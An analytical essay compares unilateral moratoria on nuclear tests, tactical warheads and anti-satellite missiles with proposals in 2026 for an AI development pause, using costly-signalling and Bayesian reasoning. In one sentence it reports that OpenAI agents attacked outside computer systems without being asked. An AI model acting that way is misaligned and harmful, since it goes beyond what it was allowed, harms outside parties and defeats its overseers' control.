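# Unilateral moratoria between rivals: nuclear tests, tactical warheads, anti-satellite missiles and the case for an AI pause

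## The three moves and what makes restraint costly

A unilateral moratorium is a halt to an activity that one state declares without a treaty and before its rival has agreed to stop. States have tried such halts, and similar one-sided cuts, with nuclear tests, battlefield warheads and missiles that destroy satellites. In each case, the rival cannot tell from the announcement alone whether the first state wants to end the contest, has finished its own work, has run short of money or hopes to make the rival look bad in the newspapers.

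In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) class moratoria as "unilateral initiatives", measures a state takes to reduce or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding that anyone else do the same. These are quick because they need no negotiation, and each side can fit its steps to its own forces, which helps when two arsenals are too different for an even trade. But without an agreement, the rival may not respond, there is no agreed way to check compliance, and the state that stopped can start again.

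### The three cases

On 28 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March, wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop its nuclear tests from 6 August to 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also refrained. The United States invited a Soviet team to measure an American test in Nevada but kept testing. By Bidgood and Revill's count, it carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months in which the Soviet Union carried out none. Gorbachev renewed the halt several times, finally in January 1987, and kept to it until the United States tested again that February.

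Six years later, the United States moved first. On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that it would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove the tactical weapons on its surface ships and attack submarines. (Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons meant for battlefield or naval use, not for striking the rival's homeland.) Bush also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He listed steps he hoped the Soviet Union would take, but said he would go ahead whether or not it took them. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with his own list, which included eliminating nuclear artillery shells and nuclear mines and halting nuclear tests for a year. Bush announced a second round in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then leading an independent Russia, replied the next day. Steps that each side announces without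 a binding agreement are called reciprocal unilateral measures. Most of these were cuts, so "moratorium" fits the 1991 case only loosely, but I include it because one side moved first without asking the other to sign anything.

The third move came on 18 April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests, in which a missile fired from the ground, air or sea flies straight at a satellite and breaks it up. *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (White House, 2022) cited a Russian test in November 2021 and a Chinese test in 2007, both of which had left long-lived debris in orbit. The commitment had no end date and did not depend on other countries doing the same, though the White House called on them to match it. About three dozen countries have since made the pledge, according to the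 Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose two bakeries on the same street both open on Sundays. Neither owner wants to, but each stays open because the other does. One owner remarks that it would be nice if everyone had Sundays off. This is cheap talk, a statement or gesture that anyone could make without giving up much, whatever their intentions. A baker who wants Sundays off could say it, but so could one who hopes the neighbour will close so that he can take the Sunday customers.

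Closing on Sundays in August, when the street is empty anyway, is hardly better than making a remark. But a baker who only wanted the neighbour's customers would not give up the best Sundays of the year to get them, so the neighbour learns something when the baker closes in December. The December closure is a costly signal, an act that shows intentions because someone with other intentions would find it too expensive to imitate.

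Restraint is a informative signal of sincerity only if a scheming state would lose more by it than a sincere one, however large the loss. The rival also has to be able to judge that difference from outside, often with poor information. The neighbour has to know how much December is worth. A government watching a test moratorium has to know how badly the other side still needs to test, which depends on how far that side has got in developing and fielding its next generation of weapons. A state that has just finished this modernisation cycle loses little by giving up testing, and American officials voiced the suspicion almost at once that the Soviet moratorium had been timed this way.

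Such a signal is meant to reassure a rival that the sender does not seek to exploit it. Most of the theory was developed for a different purpose. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon asked how leaders can make other states believe what they say about their interests when bluffing is so tempting, and he distinguished two ways of doing it.

One is to sink costs. The leader immediately spends money that can't be recovered, whatever happens next. Fearon's example is mobilising troops. The other is to tie hands, which means making a threat or promise that the leader would be punished for breaking, chiefly by an audience at home. A baker who pays a fee to cancel the Sunday flour delivery has sunk a cost. If the baker instead promises the staff every Sunday off in front of customers, the promise requires no spending, but breaking it would mean facing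 angry staff and customers who had heard it.

A rival can count a sunk cost because the other side has already borne it, but to judge tied hands it must guess whether voters, the legislature or allies would punish a leader who resumed testing. Democratic leaders are often thought to have an advantage in making this kind of commitment believable, because an opposition is ready to punish them for breaking it. Gorbachev had no opposition party to fear in 1985, and much of the penalty for resuming tests would have come from foreign opinion.

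Mobilising troops is also a way to look tough. To reassure a rival, a state has to do the reverse and give up something that would have helped it exploit that rival, such as a weapon, a programme or a run of tests. Spending heavily on something that would help the state win does not reassure the rival.

A test moratorium does not fit neatly under either of Fearon's headings, because its cost grows with every test the state forgoes and stops growing when testing resumes, though the state may then face a political penalty. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* argues that Fearon's two categories are incomplete and adds instalment costs and reducible costs. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This last result suggests that credibility does not depend only on the size of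 the sacrifice, though an experiment is very different from a general staff judging a rival's announcement.

### Halting, destroying and checking

A state that halts an activity usually keeps the means to resume it. The test site remains and its crews are still employed, so the halt can end within weeks. Russia declared a moratorium in 2019 on deploying intermediate-range missiles, and by March 2026 the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, described it as already over. Destruction is harder to reverse, because a state that has dismantled a warhead needs time and money to build another, and its rival may well notice.

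Real initiatives tend to mix the two. Under Bush's 1991 package, the United States was to destroy many of the naval weapons it withdrew but put the rest into central storage, and bombers taken off alert could go back on. The 2022 pledge did not involve destroying any weapons. A step that is harder to reverse is also harder for the rival to dismiss, but it leaves the first mover worse off if the rival carries on.

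The rival also needs to know whether the promise is being kept. Verification means checking by an outsider, and in a treaty the parties agree beforehand on who may inspect what. A unilateral measure typically has no such arrangement, so the rival must rely on national technical means, the satellites, seismometers and other sensors it can use without the other side's help. These may miss a hidden violation, just as the second baker, watching from across the street, can see that the shutters are down but not whether bread is leaving by the back door.

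The three activities differ in how easily a rival can detect them. Distant seismometers can pick up an underground nuclear explosion, although very small tests are harder to detect. Destroying a satellite is even harder to hide. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris on the day of Russia's 2021 test, according to the Lowy Institute. Stored warheads are the hardest of the three to detect, because satellite photos of a bunker may not show what is inside it.

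The state that goes first can make up some of the difference by opening its own facilities to outsiders, a practice known as demonstrative verification. The United States did this after President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. It publicised the destruction of its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, and the invitation was accepted. But Bidgood and Revill cite a later interview with Sergei Rogov, director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, who thought the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Evidence can establish whether a particular building still makes anthrax, but it does much less to change what a suspicious general believes about other buildings.

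### The same question about AI

In September 2026 this became a dispute about artificial intelligence. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their most capable models, usually called frontier models. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. The question was who would go first. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July staff from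 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition acknowledging that no lab was in a position to slow down alone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down anyway, without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the calls for a slowdown were a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt. In the language of signalling, he was calling them cheap talk. Amodei addressed the same question for countries, arguing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or else Chinese projects would pull ahead.

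Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies' reluctance to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better if both held back, yet each is tempted to press on whatever the other does. Motives also come under suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. The proposal may still be sincere, but a rival would want to know what Anthropic would lose by slowing down, just as Reagan's officials wanted to know what the Soviet Union would lose by halting its tests.

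"Slowing down" also covers several different proposals. A unilateral AI pause here means a halt to frontier development by one country or company while its rivals remain free to continue. A conditional pause begins on one side but ends if others do not follow within a stated time, much as Gorbachev's first moratorium was due to lapse on 1 January 1986. Amodei proposed neither in his essay. He explained that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and the only step Anthropic took by itself was to promise outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The promise offered a means of verification, though there was not yet much restraint to verify. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be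 built safely.

A company can pause only its own work. Its competitors carry on, perhaps with some of its customers and staff, and the country's overall pace may hardly change. A government can bind every developer within its borders, including those who object, but it cannot bind laboratories abroad, and the risk it takes is a national one. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would learn something about Anthropic, but Beijing would learn very little about Washington's intentions, because Anthropic does not speak for Washington. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, the heads of the companies asked for a slowdown while President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. Gorbachev, Bush and Harris, by contrast, each spoke for the state that owned the weapons.

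## The case for stopping first

The argument for going first is older than any of the three moves. In October 1961 Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, spoke at Harvard to Tocsin, a student disarmament group. According to the campus newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told the students that the great powers had geared themselves to respond to one another, so that each military move drew another in return. He found some hope in this pattern, since if one build-up could prompt another, perhaps the same was true of reductions. The next year he published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which explained how one state might start such a reduction without waiting for a treaty.

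### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Osgood named his strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government publicly announces a modest step before taking it, as part of a declared policy of lowering tension. It invites the rival to respond in some form but doesn't demand it, and carries out the step on schedule regardless. If the rival responds, the next step can be riskier. If it doesn't, the government continues taking small steps for a considerable time, even when relations worsen elsewhere. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so a rival that exploits a step gains little.

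The initiator invites a response instead of demanding one because negotiations tend to produce a waiting game, in which each side does nothing while it tries to force concessions from the other. An essay in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of Osgood's rules for escaping this. The steps should vary in kind and place, and include cultural, scientific and economic gestures as well as military ones. The opponent should not be able to predict what the next step will be, or when or where it will come, presumably so that it can't prepare a dismissal. The initiator must also be sincere, because Osgood expected both allies and enemies to notice soon enough if it was not. He compared the process to courtship, with each side making its own moves while it watches the other's.

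Much of this survives in current advice. Bidgood and Revill recommend that a state publicly demonstrate that it has kept its promise, even if the rival neither reciprocates nor believes it. But they disagree with Osgood about surprise, and recommend discussing the step privately with the rival beforehand to reduce the risk that the rival will dismiss it as a propaganda stunt. Advance notice does, however, give the rival more time to prepare a rebuttal.

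A series of American and Soviet moves in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, looked like a trial of GRIT. In a speech at American University on 10 June, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not do so. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered factories to stop producing strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also agreed to hold off atmospheric tests while negotiators worked on a treaty. Within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed to install a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

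By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose book *The Kennedy Experiment* the magazine quotes, thought the American initiatives had worked almost too well. Moscow had begun offering steps of its own, which Washington had to match to avoid spoiling the mood. West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching.

Kennedy probably wasn't following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, he knew the book. Bidgood, in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), points to two entries for it in the guide to Kennedy's papers, but one is for a copy sent in by a man in Ann Arbor, which is little evidence of who read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The two governments had also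 been negotiating over a test ban for five years by then, so the treaty can't be credited to the speech alone. The episode does show that when one side halts and invites the other to respond, a rival with good reason to be suspicious can make moves of its own within days.

Neither side gave up anything in 1963 that closed off its later options, which points to a weakness in GRIT. Bidgood cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival that behaves well while little is at stake may still cheat when the stakes, and so the temptation, are higher. Osgood seems to have partly shared this concern. In 1980 he published a longer list of ten criteria that put much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defected.

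### What a halt tells the rival

Osgood counted on a sequence of gestures to relax a hostile relationship. The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked the narrower question of what a suspicious government could reasonably infer from a single gesture. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modeled states that are each unsure what the other really wants, and discussed the implications for Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West, which scholars have also read through GRIT.

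In a simple version, states are either sincere or ambitious. A sincere state prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage over a rival that has stopped, and it races only because it fears the rival will not stop. An ambitious state would keep going to gain that advantage. Two sincere states can therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A step is persuasive if a sincere state would take it but an ambitious one would not.

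In practice the division is rarely so clean, and some states of each kind will halt. The rival has to judge how much more likely a sincere state is to halt than an ambitious one. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the other side is sincere, and thinks a sincere state would halt 80% of the time and an ambitious one 20% of the time. Out of 100 such states, 30 would be sincere, and 24 of those would halt. The other 70 would be ambitious, and 14 of those would halt. Of the 38 states that halt, 24 are sincere, so seeing a halt raises the rival's estimate from 30% to about 63%.

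The general formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

belief after a halt = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the rival's starting belief that the other side is sincere, s is the chance that a sincere state halts, and a is the chance that an ambitious state halts. With the numbers above, this gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63.

If ambitious states halt 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.49), or about 33%. The sincere state has given up just as much as before, but the rival has learned almost nothing. The table keeps p at 30% and s at 80% and changes only how often ambitious states halt. All figures are illustrative.

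| Ambitious states that halt | Belief after a halt | Belief if there is no halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 8% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 70% | 33% | 22% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows that carrying on is also evidence of a state's intentions. When a halt would reveal a lot about those intentions, a sincere state that keeps racing, perhaps because it is waiting for a treaty, looks more ambitious than it did before. Advocates of stopping first can fairly count this as a drawback of waiting.

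Even a belief of 63% may not be enough to make the rival stop. If the rival would gain G from mutual restraint and lose L from being deceived, it should stop only when its belief is above L / (G + L). If L is twice G, the threshold is 67%, slightly more than the 63% that a single halt produces.

A second halt, if it is as informative as the first and independent of it, would raise the belief from 63% to about 87%. With the weaker signal, which ambitious states imitate 70% of the time, it would take about ten halts to shift the belief as much as one halt with the stronger signal. Assuming independence is generous, because a state that meant to deceive its rival would probably have planned the second halt when it made the first.

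Kydd's logic favours a larger step when small ones have failed to convince anybody, but Osgood would allow riskier steps only after the rival has responded. Under GRIT, a state whose small gestures go unanswered therefore has to keep making gestures that the rival has already learned to discount. The way out is to find a step that an ambitious state would be very reluctant to take but that doesn't leave a sincere one vulnerable, which is possible in some fields but not all.

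### Dear, but not ruinous

Suppose that a halt the rival answers is worth 10 units to a sincere state. To an ambitious state it is worth only 4, since that state would have liked to go on racing. Each expects an even chance of an answer, so on average the halt brings the sincere state 5 units and the ambitious state 2. If the halt costs 1 unit, both kinds of state will make it, and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 6, neither will. Somewhere between 2 and 5, the sincere state halts and the ambitious one doesn't, and this is the range in which a halt can reassure. (These numbers are illustrative as well.)

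The range can also disappear if the ambitious state plans to resume in secret once its rival has relaxed. Suppose it expects to gain so much from this that a halt its rival answers is worth 12 units to it. It would then sacrifice up to 6 units to halt, more than the sincere state would, so it would also make any sacrifice that a sincere state would make. Kydd's condition fails because the untrustworthy state is more willing to take the risk. A larger sacrifice doesn't fix this, but making the deception less profitable would help, for instance by making secret resumption easy to detect.

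International relations scholars disagree about how often the useful range exists. Offensive realists think states must assume the worst of one another, so even two harmless states will end up competing. Others reply that a harmless state should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to be credible but not too much to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. That counts against the view that nobody can learn anything from restraint. But players in a laboratory know the payoffs, which the experimenter has set, while a government has to guess how much its rival is giving up by halting.

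A leader can also reassure a rival without making any sacrifice. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyses what happens when firms under intense competition respond to a leader's announcement by making expensive changes in expectation of cooperation. Those changes can make the announcement credible, so "nice" leaders need only say that they intend to cooperate. The argument is stronger for an AI pause than it was for a weapons test moratorium in 1985, because AI data centres have far more investors than weapons tests do.

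### An American pause addressed to Beijing

In late 2026 the fullest argument for a national pause came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland (2026) made it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay appeared. He argued that getting the danger from AI very low will take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, or make it reliably do what people intend. He said America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot gain enough time by itself and will probably need an agreement with China.

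He concluded from this that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to "signal seriousness to China". American negotiators would then try very hard to secure an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume AI development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

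In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This openness lets governments see what others are doing and enforce limits. A pause on its own would provide none of this, and Lifland treats it as a first step.

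Beijing would have to believe something slightly different from what Kydd's rival has to believe. Seriousness here means that American leaders consider AI dangerous enough to stop, and it has less to do with whether they wish China well. This makes the signal easier to send. A Chinese official might suspect that American warnings are a trick to slow Chinese laboratories, but a government playing that trick would want its own laboratories to keep working. If the country in the lead stops, it gives up the advantage the trick was supposed to protect, so the suspicion becomes harder to hold.

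Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a reason to think that nothing short of this would work. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares an openly domineering American plan with one in which well-meaning companies race ahead so that they have time to make powerful AI safe before anyone worse can build it. Buterin writes that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing", since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. In terms of the formula, sincere and ambitious Americans take the same action at the same rate, so an observer in Beijing can't tell from it which kind they are.

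A pause would be partly visible. New models would stop appearing, and if Washington had ordered the halt, shares in AI companies would fall and firms would cancel orders for chips and buildings. Beijing could read about all this in the financial press. But this market argument works only if investors expect the pause to last. If they think it will be over by spring, they will keep their shares, and Beijing may also conclude that the pause will be short. Chinese officials would find it much harder to tell whether a government laboratory had quietly carried on or a company was still training an unannounced model. For that, they would have to rely on their own intelligence or on inspectors invited in by the United States.

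Like Osgood's retained weapons, the promise to resume protects the United States if China takes advantage of the pause and keeps racing. It also gives China a reason to negotiate, because refusing would bring the competition back. But the easier it is to resume, the less an ambitious America gives up by pausing. It could stop for two months, announce that the talks had failed and start again with a better excuse. Beijing would learn little from an early pause of this kind, and the pause would become a stronger signal with each month in which American companies could have pulled further ahead and did not. Washington would also have to decide when the Chinese leadership had shown itself "determined to race", and Beijing would have to trust it to judge honestly.

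Other American policies would affect how Beijing interpreted the pause. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. If the controls stayed in place during a pause, Chinese officials might think the United States was resting while keeping its competitor short of equipment. Lifting them would be a stronger signal of goodwill, but it would also help China catch up if China did not stop too. A signal has to involve enough sacrifice to be believed without ruining the country that sends it, and lifting the controls would be hard to keep within those limits.

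### A company that stops on conditions

A company's pause would reach a different audience, its competitors. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended this kind of pause in November. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replies to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a long criticism of calls to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA) with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Irving thought Alexander had picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause.

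In Irving's version, a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable. The pause might cover only its frontier training runs, the huge computations that produce its strongest models, or it might also cover small capability experiments. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It says it would like to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen that definition over time. Its staff keep their jobs and move to alignment research and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

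Most of these provisions keep a pause from ruining the company that stops. A company that dismissed its researchers would struggle to restart, and its competitors would hire them. If it moves them to improving products instead, it keeps its people and much of its revenue. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the same forum, LessWrong, adds that the usual objection, that a less cautious company would overtake, leaves out many of the effects a pause might have. Anthropic itself made that objection in June, when it warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

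Yet each provision that makes the pause easier to survive also makes it easier to fake. A company that has just finished training a strong model might be glad of a few months to turn it into products, and could call that a pause. American officials had a similar suspicion about Soviet nuclear testing. The private definition makes this worse, because competitors can't easily judge what a company has given up when it decides for itself which projects the pause covers. Following Bidgood and Revill's advice to state an initiative's scope and limits in detail would help, as would having outsiders on the premises. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm to competitors that training had stopped, if the company let them.

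For a conditional pause to work, competitors have to believe that the first company will resume training if they carry on and will stay stopped if they join. Otherwise they may expect to take its customers at leisure, or fear that it will start training again once they have stopped. Even a credible offer matters only to companies that would prefer a joint pause to winning. A company that would keep racing whatever the others did gains only some months of easier competition. With several competitors, each also has to expect the rest to follow, so one company determined to race can undo an arrangement that all the others would prefer.

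Irving concedes that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not necessarily easier than persuading them simply to pause, because a conditional pause requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about how their rivals are responding, which companies don't usually do. A competitor that postpones one training run by three weeks may be joining the pause, or it may be short of chips. A published deadline and a plain test, such as no new frontier training runs by a named date, would reduce the ambiguity but would also remove some of the freedom that made the pause easy to start.

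Attaching a condition to a pause also makes it harder to learn from a rival's response. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between inducing cooperation now and building trust for later. When a state or a company promises to reward restraint and punish its absence, even an ambitious rival has a reason to hold back for a while. The promise may produce a joint pause, but nobody learns whether the rival wanted restraint or was only responding to the promised reward or punishment. Irving could reasonably accept this. If the aim is to gain six months in which nobody trains a more dangerous model, it doesn't matter much why the others stopped. Trust matters more for Lifland's plan, which needs restraint to last for years.

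Going first has one legal advantage over waiting for an agreement. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that decides on its own to stop has not made one. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that purely voluntary pausing therefore raises little antitrust concern, even when a company pauses under public pressure. The risk depends on how firmly companies commit to one another. Irving's pause would carry little risk at first, but working out a shared definition with other companies, as he hopes to do, could increase it.

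### Smaller steps, and stopping without an answer

Anthropic has taken some steps that resemble the start of a GRIT sequence, although Amodei rejects a pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

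Lifland's group ran the same steps through its forecasting model and got a different ranking. By its median estimate, the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

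These estimates measure lost progress towards dangerous AI, whereas Amodei was talking about lost ground against competitors, so both could be right. A six-week delay may well hurt a company commercially and still do very little for everyone else's safety. It also has two drawbacks as a signal. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. A purely selfish company might want the same things. Anthropic also disclosed the delay after deciding on it, whereas Osgood wanted the announcement first, so that outsiders could watch whether the promised step followed. The 14-day wait fits his pattern better because it is small, it was public in advance and competitors can copy it without negotiating.

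Amodei expects such steps to work through what he calls a "Race to the Top", rather than through reassurance. One company adopts a responsible practice, and the market pushes others to match it. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies soon take more interest in it. This can work even if competitors don't trust Anthropic, as long as they want the same recruits. It seems well suited to evaluators and waiting periods, which a competitor can adopt without giving up much. A full halt is different, because a company that copied it would give up the work that many of those recruits came to do, and the mechanism puts no pressure on a Chinese laboratory that hires from a different pool.

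Any company would find it hard to persuade Chinese readers. An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic's earlier call for a conditional, collective pause, then discussed it under the heading of the company's "long-term positioning". Such a reader sees an American company's talk of safety as partly branding. To change this view, a company would need to give up something that branding could not explain.

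Some people who want a company to stop first don't base their case on rivals responding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and ideally tell others to stop too. He places the burden of proof on those who continue. He also argues that advancing AI shortens the time left before it becomes dangerous, and that people who leave the laboratories and raise the alarm do change minds outside them. He accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that extreme forms of stopping could hurt the fallback plan, in which careful companies use their lead for safety research. He expects reasonable forms to help even that plan, though he is unsure. The moral part of this argument holds even if every competitor sees the halt as a stunt, but whether the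 halt makes anyone safer still depends on what those competitors do.

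## The case against stopping first

Critics of going first make three arguments. The first is that a hostile rival will explain away the restraint rather than be reassured by it. The second is that states give up only what they can spare, so the halts that do happen prove little. The third is that a rival that keeps working will use the time to catch up or pull ahead. The second and third are in some tension. If a state has given up only something it had no use for, its rival can't gain much by carrying on, so a critic has to decide which argument applies to the halt in question.

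### How a hostile image survives good news

In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, said he would rather have the discharged soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed Dulles's public statements in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), and found that Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed even when he thought its behaviour had become less hostile. Dulles attributed the better behaviour to weakness. Holsti called this an "inherent bad faith" model of the opponent. Someone who holds it sees a build-up as evidence of aggression, and takes a cut to mean that the opponent is in trouble or planning something.

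Robert Jervis made the general case in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People fit new information into what they already believe, and statesmen do this when they judge other states. Jervis thought this could be reasonable, because most evidence about intentions is ambiguous and a government that revised its opinion of a rival after every friendly gesture would be easy to fool. An official who believes that ambitious states halt about as often as sincere ones is right, by Bayes' rule, to ignore a halt.

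Jervis also wrote that leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume their rival knows it too. If the rival responds coldly to a concession, they may conclude that it wants a conflict, when it may simply not have believed them. An unanswered halt can therefore make the state that stopped more suspicious of its rival than before.

The first mover also has to guess what kind of rival it faces. Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both sides arm out of fear, and a concession can calm the other side. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state looks for signs of weakness, and a concession encourages it to ask for more. The models imply opposite policies, and a government usually has to choose between them on poor evidence.

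In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested how prior beliefs affect the reading of costly signals. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public, using the 2015 nuclear deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. They expected an observer's judgment of how costly an act is to depend on the observer's general outlook on foreign affairs, whereas most signalling models treat the cost as a fact about the act. The respondents who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs, and costly signals widened disagreement among the public.

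This result fits poorly with the laboratory findings of Yoder and Haynes. But the Americans asked about Iran had decades of hostility behind them, unlike the players in the laboratory. In this respect the Iran experiments are closer to a real government's situation, though members of the public are not officials. An official has better information about how much a rival gave up in making a concession, and may also have been promoted for being suspicious of that rival.

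Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which signals governments notice, using British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions of the people they met, and to whatever fitted their expectations. Intelligence services gave most weight to military capabilities, which they had the staff to count and were used to counting.

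A halt to nuclear testing makes a weak impression on a rival. The state that stops testing keeps its existing arsenal, so the rival's analysts count about as many weapons as before. The halt is also hard to make vivid, because it consists of explosions that did not happen. An American AI pause would have a similar problem in Beijing. Analysts there who counted American chips and data centres would find as many as before, all still running the products that American companies sell.

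A vivid impression can also be wrong. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, believing that Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. A leader who trusts a personal impression but discounts a rival's halt that required sacrifice is giving more weight to the evidence that is easier to fake.

Defenders of going first can answer that hostile images of a rival sometimes change. Reagan's view of the Soviet Union softened in his second term, and Yarhi-Milo gives much of the credit to his meetings with Gorbachev. If so, a state that halts should also seek personal contact with the rival's leaders, because the halt alone may not get their attention. Even if a halt convinces only officials who were already inclined to trust, it may give them an argument to use with colleagues who disagree, and this could change policy if they are close to power. The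 halt may also reach people outside the rival's government, such as its allies or the legislators who pay for its weapons.

China's first reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown is little evidence of how it would treat a real pause, since no American company had halted anything. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-backed Global Times said the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development. That suspicion need not reflect bad faith reasoning based on a fixed image of the enemy. Amodei's essay had also urged Washington to tighten chip export controls and to crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of someone else's, which he accused Chinese laboratories of using.

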